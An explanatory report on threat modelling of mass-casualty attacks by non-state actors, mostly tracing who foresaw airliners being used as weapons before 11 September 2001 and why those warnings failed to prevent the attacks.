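# Assessing the risk of mass-casualty attacks by non-state actors using new technology, from airliners to AI

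## What is a mass-casualty attack by a non-state actor, and what is a threat model?

A mass-casualty attack is a deliberate attack that kills or injures many people. Armies carry out such attacks in war, and non-state actors, meaning groups and individuals who belong to no government, occasionally do too. On 11 September 2001 nineteen members of al-Qaeda, an Islamist network based in Afghanistan, hijacked four airliners in the United States and killed 2,977 people. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed the Gaza Strip, led an attack on southern Israel that killed more than 1,200.

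Attacks on that scale are so rare that most countries have never suffered one, so governments have few precedents to help them prepare. Analysts therefore build threat models, which are explicit accounts of who might attack, by what steps, against what defences and with what harm. This is harder for new technology, because a tool that nobody has yet misused has no record of attacks to study. Airliners had no such record before 2001, although several people had imagined crashing them into buildings. The same lack of precedent complicates much of the current debate about artificial intelligence (AI).

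### Who counts as a non-state actor

A non-state actor is a group or individual that is not part of a recognised government. The best-known legal definition comes from Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council passed in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from such actors. Its definition covers any individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* says this is deliberately broader than "terrorist".

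Terrorism requires a political motive as well. *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2025*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (Palmer, McCabe et al., 2025), defines it as violence or threats by which non-state actors pursue political goals through a broad psychological impact. This definition excludes drug cartels, whose aims are economic. But a cartel is still a non-state actor, and so is a person who wants to kill strangers for no cause. The broader term is better suited to studying very large attacks, since the number of dead does not depend on the killer's reasons. However, most published statistics count only terrorism, so they miss some of the people the broader term covers.

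Hamas is hard to classify because it ran ministries and a police force in Gaza. Palmer and colleagues report that in early 2025 it still controlled territory, as did Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen. Their indicators of a capable group include territory, state support and a hierarchical command, and an organisation with all of these can train and arm people on a scale closer to that of a small army than a small cell. On the UN's wording, Hamas remains a non-state actor because it acts under no state's lawful authority. The difference between a non-state actor and a government can be small. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, a former al-Qaeda affiliate in Syria, seized power in Damascus in December 2024, and men who had been non-state actors for years were soon running a government with much the same fighters and weapons.

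The term "non-state actor" classifies attackers by their legal status, which is a poor guide to how much harm they can do. The attack of 7 October is good evidence about what movements that govern territory next to their target can do, but weak evidence about what three people with a van or one person with a laptop can do.

### How many deaths make a mass-casualty attack

There is no agreed number of deaths that makes an attack "mass-casualty". The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), a yearly count by a think tank in Sydney, applies the phrase to the shooting at Bondi Beach in December 2025, in which two attackers killed 15 people. Janes' *Help Centre*, the guide to a defence-intelligence company's database, sets a much higher threshold of at least 100 deaths for the grade "extreme", although structural damage to an iconic national building can also qualify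 an attack.

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023*, the public version of an internal assessment of risks from floods to terrorism, sorts death tolls into five levels, labelled from "minor" to "catastrophic": 1 to 8, 9 to 40, 41 to 200, 201 to 1,000, and more than 1,000. The toll at Bondi Beach, the worst terrorist attack in Australia's history, would fall in the second level, "limited". Those of 11 September and 7 October would both fall in the top level.

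A catastrophic attack is roughly one at the most severe end of whichever scale a writer uses, and a thousand deaths is a fair rule of thumb. But deaths need not be the only measure. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK Government scores seven kinds of impact, and it raised its rating for the loss of drinking water to "catastrophic" after finding that the effect on essential services would be much worse than it had thought. Some AI developers have set their own harm thresholds in their safety policies.

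The measured frequency of mass-casualty attacks depends heavily on the number of deaths used to define them. The Institute for Economics & Peace counted one terrorist attack that killed more than 100 people in 2025 (it killed 120) and five in 2024. With a threshold of 1,000 deaths, the count is zero for both years and one for 2023.

### What attacks usually do

Most attacks kill very few people. The same index records 2,944 terrorist attacks and 5,582 deaths worldwide in 2025, or fewer than two deaths per attack. Nearly all of those deaths were in countries already in conflict. The attacks of 11 September killed more than half as many people in one morning as terrorists killed worldwide in 2025.

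Lone individuals carried out 93 per cent of fatal terrorist attacks in Western countries over the last five years, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace, and these attacks mostly killed few people. The West had 52 terrorist incidents in 2024 and about 15 deaths, a toll inferred from the institute's figures for 2025. Deaths rose to 57 in 2025, largely because of a few attacks such as the Bondi Beach attack and the truck attack in New Orleans.

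A longer American record has the same shape. The Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Killers*, from a libertarian think tank in Washington, lists 208 people who killed at least one person in a politically motivated attack on US soil between 1975 and 2025. The median killer murdered one person. The mean is 17, and the gap between the two figures comes almost entirely from 11 September and the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168. Those two attacks account for 88 per cent of the 3,577 dead. (Cato's figure for 11 September is 2,979, two more than the usual one.)

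### From a threat to an expected harm

A threat model starts with the attacker. Analysts usually separate the attacker's intent, which is the wish to carry out an attack, from capability, which is the skills, materials and organisation to do it. The US Department of Homeland Security's *DHS Risk Lexicon* (2010) distinguishes an "adversary", who may have the intent to do harm without the means, from a "threat", which has both.

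Palmer and colleagues use a grid of capability and intent to rank groups by the danger they pose to the United States. A capable group that has shown the intent to attack Americans is a direct threat, and a weak group with the same intent is an indirect one. A capable group with no recent sign of such intent is a latent threat. Latent threats are difficult to handle because intentions can change faster than anyone can respond. Capability is also hard to judge from a group's size. Palmer and colleagues note that al-Qaeda carried out its major attacks on the United States with far fewer people and less money than the strongest groups have today.

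The model then needs at least one scenario, which is a possible course of events described in enough detail to debate. A scenario specifies the attackers, their method, their target and the defences in their way. DHS uses the term "attack path" for the steps from planning and preparation to execution, which can include recruiting people, raising money and watching the target. A single threat model may contain dozens of scenarios, most of which will never happen.

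The UK Government plans for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after highly unlikely extremes are excluded. This is a sensible way to decide how many hospital beds to keep ready, but a less reliable way to judge how dangerous a class of attack is overall, because the excluded extremes may account for much of the danger.

To judge the overall danger, analysts multiply. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, give the standard formula in a study of how small wars affect the risk of catastrophic terrorism:

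expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often someone attempts an attack of the given kind, say per year. The success rate is the conditional probability that an attack succeeds given that someone attempts it. Severity is the average harm from a successful attack. The product of the three is the long-run average harm, in deaths per year if severity is measured in deaths.

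Intent mostly affects the attempt rate, and capability mostly affects the other two terms. But capability can also affect the attempt rate, because people who expect to fail often do not try. A tool that makes attacks easier can therefore raise both the attempt rate and the success rate. A change that raises one term can also lower another. A plot that needs a team may do more harm if it succeeds, but it also gives the police more people to notice. The Institute for Economics & Peace found that lone attackers in the West were three times as likely to carry out their attack as groups of two or more.

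Kempkey and colleagues use the formula to find which terms matter most, not to calculate a precise number. When they call a rise in a term "likely," they mean that it is probable, not necessarily large. A made-up example shows why this caution is justified. Suppose a country faces two kinds of attack.

| | Ordinary attack | Rare attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 0.05 (one every 20 years) |
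| Success rate | 50% | 20% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 3 | 5,000 |
| Successful attacks per century | 1,000 | 1 |
| Expected deaths per year | 30 | 50 |

Ordinary attacks outnumber the rare one by a thousand to one, so measured by number of attacks, terrorism in this country is almost entirely small attacks. Measured by expected deaths, the rare attack matters more, because it accounts for 50 of the 80 expected each year.

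Suppose an analyst has thirty years of records. There is about a 74 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 30) that they contain no successful rare attack, in which case an analyst who relies on them alone will estimate the danger at 30 deaths a year instead of 80. Now suppose the rare attack's true success rate is 2 per cent. Its expected harm drops to 5 deaths a year, so ordinary attacks account for most of the danger, and the chance of thirty years without a disaster rises to 97 per cent. The danger from the rare attack differs tenfold between the two cases, but thirty years without a disaster is likely in both, so the records are weak evidence of which case is true.

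The American figures follow much the same pattern. Cato's total averages about 70 deaths a year over the 51 years, or about 8 without the two largest attacks.

### Ignoring a real danger, overreacting to an imagined one

Analysts can err by dismissing a real danger because no such attack has happened yet, or by convincing themselves and their governments to fear one that does not exist.

The standard example of dismissing a threat is the American view of al-Qaeda before September 2001, which the 9/11 Commission examined in *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its 2004 report. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the September attacks. A few months before them, a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center warned against recasting counterterrorism as a fight against "catastrophic" terrorism. He argued that such labels did not fit most of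 the terrorism the country was likely to face or most of the harm it caused. He was right about the number of attacks but badly wrong about the harm: in Cato's record, the September 2001 attacks account for 83 per cent of all the deaths in half a century.

Presidents Clinton and Bush and their advisers told the 9/11 Commission that they had understood bin Laden was a danger, but the commission judged that they had not grasped how many people he might kill, or how soon. In terms of the formula, they had largely underestimated severity. Even Richard Clarke, the White House official who pressed hardest for action, asked his superiors a week before the attacks to imagine hundreds of dead, when the attacks would kill thousands. The commission also warned that hindsight makes the signals that mattered look far clearer than they did among all the others at the time.

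The Cato Institute argues against overreacting to politically motivated attacks, a threat it calls "small and vastly overstated". It puts an American's chance of dying in such an attack at about 1 in 4 million a year, compared with 1 in 14,000 for other homicides, and finds no statistically significant rise in the frequency of attacks since 1975. It is responding to the Trump administration's decision, after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, to turn federal counterterrorism towards left-wing groups. Cato considers this an assault on political liberty that the level of risk does not justify. Fear of attacks also uses up money, reduces freedom, and diverts attention from dangers more likely to kill people.

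Cato argues that leaving out two attacks could not change the totals so radically unless terrorism were a small problem. But leaving them out would also change the totals radically if the danger lay mainly in rare, enormous attacks, as in the invented country above. The low average risk is a good reason not to fear the typical attacker, but it is much weaker evidence about the next very large attack, particularly if the means of carrying one out are changing.

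Spending heavily against an imagined danger is also harder to recognize as an error than ignoring a real one. When an attack happens, the government learns that it ignored a real danger and usually appoints a commission to investigate. But years without an attack could mean either that the precautions worked or that there was nothing to stop, so a government may never learn that the danger was imagined.

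## Who foresaw that airliners could be used as weapons?

Quite a few people foresaw that airliners could be used as weapons. Hijackers threatened to crash an airliner into a sensitive site as early as 1972, and by 2001 people in several US agencies had written the scenario down, although some American officials said after 11 September 2001 that nobody could have predicted such an attack. Brian Michael Jenkins (2023), in *The Terrorist Threat to Transportation Targets and Preventive Measures*, concludes that nobody predicted the precise attack, but that hijacked airliners crashing into buildings were "neither unimaginable, nor unimagined". Jenkins is an American analyst who in 1972 started the terrorism research programme at RAND, a policy research institute. He gave some of the warnings himself, so his account needs checking against other records where they exist.

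### Accidents, and what the towers' engineers assumed

On 28 July 1945 a US Army B-25 bomber flying through fog hit the Empire State Building in New York and killed 14 people. The toll could have been far higher, but it was a Saturday morning, few people were at work, and the floors above the crash were largely vacant and held little that would burn, according to Discover's *What We Learned About Tall Buildings from the World Trade Center Collapse*. Firefighters put out the blaze in 40 minutes. The building's engineers had also designed its riveted steel frame for wind loads well beyond the momentum of the bomber, according to Fire Engineering's *Collapse Lessons*. In May 1946 a smaller military aircraft, also lost in fog, hit the 58th floor of 40 Wall Street, killing the five people on board and nobody else.

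These accidents were a poor guide to the damage a jet would do. A loaded B-25 weighed 14 tons and cruised at 230 miles per hour. A Boeing 767 can weigh 198 tons at take-off, and the one that hit the World Trade Center's south tower was flying at about 590 miles per hour, according to Discover. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a 767 at full weight and that speed carries roughly 90 times the bomber's, not counting the energy in the jet's fuel.

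The engineers of the twin towers did consider a jet hitting them. *WTC Designed To Survive A Plane Crash* (Steins, 2001) quotes a Chicago Tribune report in which a fellow engineer recalled Leslie Robertson, the towers' structural engineer, saying, "I designed it for a 707 to smash into it." The Boeing 707 was the standard large airliner of the 1960s and, at 168 tons, not much lighter than a 767. But Robertson explained after the attacks that his team had imagined an airliner lost in fog and looking for a place to land, and that they had not designed for the burning fuel.

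The towers' engineers had foreseen an accidental collision but not an attack. An attacker can fly fast and choose a plane full of fuel, whereas a lost pilot flies slowly and tries to miss the building. The south tower stood for 56 minutes after impact and the north tower for 102, before fire brought down the damaged structures.

### Criminals and suicidal individuals

In November 1972 three men hijacked a Southern Airways flight soon after it left Birmingham, Alabama. They threatened to crash it into the nuclear facilities at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the operators shut down the reactors. In his chapter for Clarke and Broekaert's *25 Years After 9/11* (2026), Jenkins describes the hijackers as ordinary criminals, not terrorists. They used the threat to get what they wanted and did not carry it out.

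Hijackers around the world had made an attempt every six days on average since 1968, but airlines had resisted strict security. According to Jenkins, the Oak Ridge threat persuaded the US government to require the screening of every passenger. The rule was in force by 1973, and airport staff began using metal detectors and inspecting hand luggage. This was probably the most important practical result of any airliner scenario before 2001, although the checks addressed hijacking in general. They kept guns off planes but did nothing to stop a hijacker who got on board from crashing the plane.

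In February 1974 Samuel Byck, an unemployed salesman, tried to hijack an airliner and have it flown into the White House to kill President Nixon. He shot a police officer dead at Baltimore-Washington airport, forced his way onto a Delta plane that was preparing to leave, and shot both pilots, one of them fatally. The plane never left the gate. Police fired into the aircraft and wounded him, and he killed himself.

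Several later cases came closer to success. In 1977 a hijacker in Malaysia shot the pilot and co-pilot of an airliner, which then crashed. In 1979 a Serbian nationalist hijacked a plane in the United States and demanded another, which he hoped to crash into the Communist Party's headquarters in Belgrade. In 1987 a former airline employee shot the crew of a flight in California, and everyone on board died. None of the three attackers belonged to an organised campaign to use planes against buildings, but the 1977 and 1987 attacks showed that one armed passenger could bring down an airliner by killing the crew.

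The closest precedent came in April 1994, when an off-duty pilot travelling as a passenger on a Federal Express cargo flight attacked the crew and tried to crash the plane into the company's headquarters in Memphis. (Jenkins's 2023 chronology places the building in Nashville.) He was willing to die, but he was alone, and the injured crew fought him off and landed. Five months later, a suicidal man crashed a single-engine Cessna onto the South Lawn of the White House, and the plane slid into the building. A light aircraft does little damage, but his flight showed that a pilot could reach one of the most closely guarded buildings in the world.

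### Terrorist plots, firm and doubtful

The first people to die because of this scenario were killed in February 1973, when Israeli fighters shot down a Libyan airliner over the occupied Sinai, killing 108. Jenkins writes that the Israelis feared a deliberate crash into Tel Aviv, but the crew had lost their way.

Jenkins and the 9/11 Commission between them describe the following plots and reports from the years before the attacks. The evidence behind them varies widely.

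| Date | Plan | Outcome or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Members of the Abu Nidal Organization, a Palestinian group, would crash a hijacked Pan Am jumbo jet into Tel Aviv | The pilots escaped at Karachi, and the hijackers could not fly the plane |
| 1993 | A Sudanese air force pilot would bomb Egypt's presidential palace, then crash into the US embassy in Cairo | An informant described it in connection with a New York trial; it never went beyond talk |
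| December 1994 | Algerian hijackers would crash an Air France jet in Paris | French commandos stormed the plane in Marseille |
| Early 1995 | Two plotters discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters | One of them told Philippine authorities |
| October 1996 | Iranian extremists would crash a hijacked Japanese airliner into Tel Aviv | Intelligence report |
| August 1998 | A group of Libyans would crash a plane into the World Trade Center | Uncorroborated intelligence report |
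| September 1998 | Someone would fly an aircraft full of explosives into a US city | Uncorroborated; the source had walked into a US consulate in East Asia |
| November 1998 | Islamists would crash a plane into a ceremony at Atatürk's tomb in Turkey | A militant later faced a treason charge over the alleged plot |
| June 2001 | Bin Laden wanted to attack leaders at the Genoa summit with an explosives-filled plane | Egyptian intelligence reportedly intercepted a message |

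This list is less impressive than it may sound. Jenkins says that officials generally dismissed the reported plots as far-fetched, "which they were", and that the informant who described the Cairo plan was not entirely reliable. The hijackers' aim is uncertain even in the Air France case, which writers often cite as a rehearsal for 2001. French authorities said the hijackers had discussed the Eiffel Tower, but the 9/11 Commission thought it more likely that they meant to blow up the plane over Paris.

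The Karachi hijackers depended on the airline's own pilots, who could escape or refuse. A group that wanted to crash a large jet into a chosen building therefore needed a member who could fly it and was willing to die.

The 1995 statement has the most direct connection to the attacks of 2001. It came from Abdul Hakim Murad, an accomplice of Ramzi Yousef, who had organised the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The two were planning to bomb 12 airliners crossing the Pacific, a plot known as Bojinka, which Jenkins estimates could have killed 4,000 people. After a chemical fire in their Manila apartment exposed the plot, Murad told the Philippine authorities that he and Yousef had also talked about flying a plane into the headquarters of the CIA.

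This was a minor part of the plan. Jenkins says it involved a light aircraft, and that bin Laden later rejected the idea as paltry. But another conspirator, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, escaped arrest and kept developing the use of aircraft as weapons. He first proposed crashing ten airliners into targets on both US coasts. In early 1999 bin Laden told him to go ahead with a version of this proposal.

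The reports of August and September 1998 reached Washington a few months before that decision, and neither matches the plot that bin Laden approved. An official who believed both would have looked for Libyans, or for a plane packed with explosives. The reports were right about the general method, and one named the right building, but neither offered a lead to the people who carried out the attack.

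### Jenkins's warnings

Jenkins raised the scenario in public at least three times. In an interview with ABC News on 12 December 1983, he noted, without making a forecast, that hijackers had in the past "threatened to crash airliners into major buildings".

He went further in 1989, at a conference on aviation security in Herzliya, Israel. His paper *The Terrorist Threat to Commercial Aviation*, published by RAND that year, described "the nightmare of governments", in which suicidal terrorists would hijack an airliner, kill or replace the crew, and crash into a city or a vital facility. Replacing the crew is the most prescient detail, since it would solve the problem that defeated the Karachi hijackers. According to his chapter for Clarke and Broekaert, he mentioned the scenario again in testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 9 July 1996, by which time more plots had come to light.

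His other testimony better shows how he ranked the danger. In spoken remarks to another Senate committee on 11 September 1989, he called the sabotage of aircraft "probably the biggest threat we confront today" (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Threat of Terrorism and Government Responses to Terrorism*, 1990). He expected terrorists' tactics to change little, because their existing methods worked and they had almost unlimited targets. "They do not have to innovate," he said. He noticed that hijackers were learning about cockpit procedures, but he connected this with hostage-taking and rescue attempts and did not mention suicide crashes.

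This was a reasonable ranking in 1989. A bomb had destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie nine months earlier, killing 270 people, and no terrorist group had yet flown an airliner into a building. The next witness, Robert Kupperman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, was more worried about chemical weapons and attacks on power grids and banking networks. Jenkins had foreseen al-Qaeda's method, but he did not forecast that terrorists would soon use it or rank it first when senators asked what to worry about.

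### What US officials had written down

On 17 July 1996, eight days after Jenkins's testimony to the Intelligence Committee, TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island. President Clinton responded by creating a commission on aviation safety and security under Vice President Al Gore. Clinton appointed Jenkins to the commission, according to the author biography in Jenkins's *Saving City Lifelines*.

The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security came close to foreseeing the use of airliners as weapons. Its *Final Report* (1997) warned that more terrorists were working alone or in improvised groups, and that some were "not afraid to die in carrying out their designs". It cited Yousef's conviction for the Bojinka plot. The commissioners judged that chemical agents, biological agents and missiles posed no significant threat to aviation at the time, but thought it short-sighted not to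 prepare for them.

Yet the report does not mention suicide hijacking or the use of aircraft as weapons, as the 9/11 Commission later pointed out. Its main concern was bombs on planes. Congress had already provided more than $400 million for explosives detectors and other security improvements, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated American airlines, had ordered 54 advanced detection machines. Jenkins, one of the commissioners, had described the suicide-crash scenario to the Senate just over two weeks before Clinton announced the commission, so it is hard to attribute the omission to nobody involved having thought of it.

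The FAA's security office was considering the possibility of suicide hijackings by March 1998, according to the Associated Press, although it had no specific intelligence of a plot. The Los Angeles Times, in *Suicide Hijacking Idea Was Ignored*, reported the 9/11 Commission's preliminary finding that aviation officials had discounted the likelihood of such attacks and concentrated on explosives and other concerns.

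At the White House, Richard Clarke had worried about the danger from aircraft since the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta. After the Defense Department declined to contribute, he tried to arrange an air defence for the Games with the Treasury Department's resources. In 1998 he chaired a tabletop exercise to show how poorly Washington was still protected. In his scenario, terrorists seized a Learjet on the ground in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards a target in the capital.

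Clarke asked officials from the Pentagon, the FAA and the Secret Service what they could do. The Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, but the pilots would need rules of engagement from the president, and no mechanism existed for getting them in time. The exercise ended without a clear solution, but it showed a specific decision that nobody was ready to make, which a written warning seldom does.

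In August 1999 the FAA's intelligence analysts wrote a paper on the threat of a hijacking by bin Laden. They listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among a few principal scenarios but judged it unlikely, because they believed al-Qaeda wanted the release of Omar Abdel Rahman, an Egyptian cleric in an American prison, and of other captives. A hijacker who wants to exchange hostages for prisoners has to keep the hostages alive and negotiate. A suicide hijacking "does not offer an opportunity for dialogue", the analysts wrote, so they considered it an option of last resort.

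The analysts' conclusion followed from their premise that al-Qaeda would hijack a plane to free prisoners, and they had some evidence for that premise. In December 1998 the president's daily intelligence briefing had included a report that bin Laden was involved in planning such a hijacking. But the analysts were judging the whole organisation by one of its possible aims. If al-Qaeda mainly wanted to kill Americans, it didn't need an opportunity to negotiate.

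In September 1999 Rex Hudson, a researcher at the Library of Congress, finished a government study called *The Sociology and Psychology of Terrorism*. He wrote that al-Qaeda suicide bombers could crash an aircraft packed with high explosives into the Pentagon, the CIA's headquarters or the White House. He named the right organisation and one of the buildings it hit. But he listed this as one of several ways al-Qaeda might retaliate for the American missile strikes of 1998, and most of the long study was about who becomes a terrorist and why.

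Military planners also foresaw the possibility. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which guards the airspace of the United States and Canada, held exercises against aircraft used as weapons. Its planners imagined the aircraft coming from overseas, perhaps carrying a weapon of mass destruction. One proposed scenario had a hijacked foreign flight crash into the Pentagon, but the planners dropped it early, partly because they thought it unrealistic and partly because it would distract from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. A trial attorney at the Justice Department, apparently on his own initiative, had also analysed the legal questions that would arise if the military had to shoot down an American airliner.

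UPI's *New Sept. 11 report shows U.S. blunders* (2005) describes a warning that the FAA gave to airports in spring 2001. The agency reasoned that if a hijacker wanted to die in a spectacular explosion instead of bargaining for prisoners, "a domestic hijacking would probably be preferable". All four planes that al-Qaeda seized a few months later were on domestic flights.

Together, these documents describe most elements of the attack, but none describes them all. Clarke, Hudson and the consulate's visitor all assumed that the attackers would bring explosives, but the fuel in a large airliner was enough. NORAD expected the plane to come from abroad, which would have given it time to identify the target and send up interceptors. The attackers' suicide, the domestic flight and the Pentagon as a target each appear in a different paper, and one can put them together only in hindsight.

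### The red team at the World Trade Center

The World Trade Center was the one place where people who had imagined a plane attack could also change the building. On 26 February 1993 Yousef's group exploded a van bomb in the garage beneath the complex, killing six people. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the complex, brought in Kroll Associates, a private investigation and security firm, to help improve its defences. Jenkins, then Kroll's deputy chairman, led a red team whose job was to think of how terrorists might attack next.

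Most of what follows comes from Jenkins's chapter for Clarke and Broekaert, written more than thirty years later. By his account the team avoided predicting probabilities and sorted its scenarios into three classes:

- more likely events that would cause few casualties
- less likely events that would be deadlier
- unlikely but possible events that could threaten the structure of the building

The first scenario among the threats to the structure was a plane crashing into one of the towers. Jenkins cites the 1945 crash into the Empire State Building as the precedent.

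Charlie Maikish, the director of the World Trade Center, wanted the security specialists, engineers and architects to produce a response to every scenario. The security specialists objected that there was no point in considering the plane crash, since they could hardly put missile batteries on the roofs. Maikish replied that even if they could not stop a plane, they could do a better job of getting people out.

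Jenkins writes that the evacuation after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing took more than seven hours, as people felt their way down dark stairwells full of smoke. About a thousand people were injured, most of them by inhaling smoke. The Port Authority then installed emergency lighting, marked the handrails with fluorescent tape and pressurised the stairwells to keep smoke out. Tenants also had to appoint evacuation marshals and hold regular drills, which Jenkins considers the most important change.

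At one meeting Jenkins also asked the people around the table to write down the probability of another attack on the World Trade Center, and their answers averaged 10 per cent. The estimate covered any kind of attack, not just a plane crash, and Jenkins calls the answers "purely subjective guesses". He doesn't say what period it covered. A 10 per cent chance each year would mean about a 59 per cent chance of at least one attack between the bombing and September 2001, while a 10 per cent chance over the life of the building would make an attack by 2001 much less likely.

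Jenkins had told a shorter version of the story in his *Remarks Before the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States* (March 2003). He testified that the team had included a deliberate plane crash among its theoretical scenarios, considered it a remote possibility that little could be done to prevent, and recommended measures for rapid evacuation. He added that the team could not assign a specific probability to a second attack of any kind. The two versions agree on the main points, which is some reason to trust them. But both come from Jenkins, and he gave both after the September 11 attacks, when he already knew which scenario had come true.

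### How much the preparations helped

About 17,400 people were in the towers when the first plane hit. Jenkins reports that 2,192 of them died, along with 414 emergency responders and the 147 passengers and crew of the two planes. About 15,000 people got out, including almost everyone below the floors where the planes struck. He gives Maikish much of the credit.

Independent investigators partly agree. In its chapter on the emergency response, the 9/11 Commission concluded that the Port Authority's changes and training had greatly aided the evacuation. Some survivors said they owed their lives to the glowing strips on the stairs and handrails. The commission found that the general evacuation took more than four hours in 1993, a lower figure than Jenkins's, and under one hour in 2001 for most people who could walk down and were not trapped.

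But that comparison overstates the effect of the new measures. The 1993 bomb went off at the bottom of the complex, cutting the power and sending smoke up the stairwells that people were trying to descend. In 2001 the fires were high in the towers, above most of the people who escaped. People below the impacts might well have got out faster the second time even without the improvements. For nearly everyone above the impacts, better lighting and more practice could not have helped, because the planes had cut the stairs.

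The evidence on drills is mixed as well. Jenkins remembers drills for all employees, in which people walked down a couple of flights and took the lift back to work. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that investigated the collapses, reported in 2005 that slightly more than half of the survivors had never used a stairwell in the towers before that day. One tenant, the bank Morgan Stanley, made some of the most serious preparations. Richard Rescorla, its head of security at the towers, was convinced that terrorists would return, and he persuaded the firm to make drills compulsory. Nearly all of its 2,700 employees survived, but Rescorla died while making sure they were safe.

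The early hour of the attack may have saved more people than any of this. The towers were less than half full at 8:46 a.m., and the same federal investigators estimated that about 14,000 people might have died if both had been full, because not everyone could have gotten down the stairs in time.

It is also unclear how much the plane scenario contributed. After the bombing, the Port Authority already had ample reason to light the stairs, keep out smoke and train its tenants, and might have done all of this even if nobody on Jenkins's team had thought of a plane.

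## Why did the airliner scenarios not prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001?

The best-known answer is that the US government suffered a failure of imagination. The 9/11 Commission also found failures of policy, capabilities and management, but it put imagination first. Officials had written down many scenarios, which the commission collected, but it objected that agencies had left the imagining to individuals. Richard Clarke told the commission that his worry about aircraft came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from any warning by the intelligence agencies. The commission wanted agencies to make imagination a routine, even bureaucratic, task, so that a scenario would lead one official to look for evidence and another to change a defence.

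American intelligence already had a routine of this kind. After Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, analysts spent decades working out how to get warning of the next one, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. The commission concluded that before September 2001 these methods "were not really tried" against al-Qaeda, rather than tried and found to fail. The important exception was al-Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

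### The four steps of warning

The methods vary, but the 9/11 Commission found that nearly all of them share four steps. Most of the omissions it listed were by the Counterterrorist Center, the CIA unit responsible for warning of terrorist attacks.

| Step | What officials left out |
|---|---|
| Imagine how a surprise attack might happen | The Center did not analyse how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon, and it did no red-team analysis from the enemy's side |
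| List indicators of the most dangerous possibilities | The Center drew up no list of signs that someone was preparing such an attack |
| Collect intelligence on those indicators | Nobody told the intelligence agencies to look for the signs |
| Adopt defences, or at least arrange an earlier warning | Neither intelligence agencies nor aviation experts analysed the defences inside aircraft or against aircraft that terrorists controlled |

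Each step depends on the one before. Officials will struggle to list indicators for an attack that nobody has thought through, and they cannot collect evidence of an indicator until someone has listed it.

The commission believed that a red team would soon have seen that the plot's main constraint was finding a suicide operative who could fly a large jet. Terrorists had never had one before. Al-Qaeda had already found people willing to die in suicide truck bombings, but it also needed pilots, and only four of the nineteen hijackers flew the planes.

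A binding constraint is a good place to look for signs of a plot, because every version of the plan has to overcome it. The hijackers could change the date, the flights or the targets, but some of them still had to learn to fly. Flight training is also easier to observe than intentions, because it takes months, is expensive and happens at schools that keep records.

*The System Was Blinking Red*, the 9/11 Commission report's chapter on the months before the attacks, describes how two FBI offices came across this indicator in the summer of 2001. In July an agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote to headquarters that a surprising number of people of interest to investigators were attending aviation schools in the state, and that bin Laden might be sending them. He recommended that the FBI list the country's flight schools, contact them and seek visa information on their applicants.

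The Phoenix agent in effect proposed the second and third steps by himself, although he was mainly worried about a bomb on a plane, as at Lockerbie. No manager at headquarters saw his memo before the attacks.

In August agents in Minneapolis began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. When an agent at headquarters complained that Minneapolis was trying to get people "spun up", a Minneapolis supervisor agreed and said he was trying to stop somebody from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. The agent at headquarters dismissed the idea.

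On 23 August George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, received a briefing on the case, titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Tenet saw no link to al-Qaeda and regarded the case as the FBI's business. If the Counterterrorist Center had kept a list of indicators for suicide hijacking, the briefing's title alone would have matched an item on it.

This indicator had limits. The FAA commented at the time that Middle Easterners often attended American flight schools. The four men who flew the planes on 11 September already had pilot's licences and did not stand out as Moussaoui did, so a watch on flight schools might have caught him and missed them. Catching him might still have been enough to stop the attacks. He had received money from Ramzi Binalshibh, one of the plot's organisers, and the commission thought that a maximum effort could conceivably have led investigators to Binalshibh.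 It also thought that publicity about Moussaoui's arrest might have derailed the plot.

### An error about motive

In a 1999 paper, the FAA's analysts considered a suicide hijacking but wrongly dismissed it as unlikely. They reasoned soundly from a false premise, that al-Qaeda would want to bargain for prisoners.

The government had evidence against that premise. In a National Intelligence Estimate of July 1995, their most formal kind of assessment, the intelligence agencies had concluded that the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 wanted to kill many people rather than achieve a more traditional political goal. Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the Counterterrorist Center, told Congress that the bombers had hoped to topple both towers and kill thousands. According to *Statement of Paul R. Pillar to the Joint Inquiry* (2002), the FAA itself had arranged briefings for the aviation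 industry at which CIA and FBI specialists presented much of the estimate. Al-Qaeda's suicide truck bombings of two American embassies in 1998 had not offered an opportunity for dialogue either.

The FAA was still receiving evidence for its assumption that hijackers would take hostages to bargain with. In May 2001, American officials received reports of a possible plot to take hostages and exchange them for prisoners, and the FAA warned airlines about a possible hijacking with that aim.

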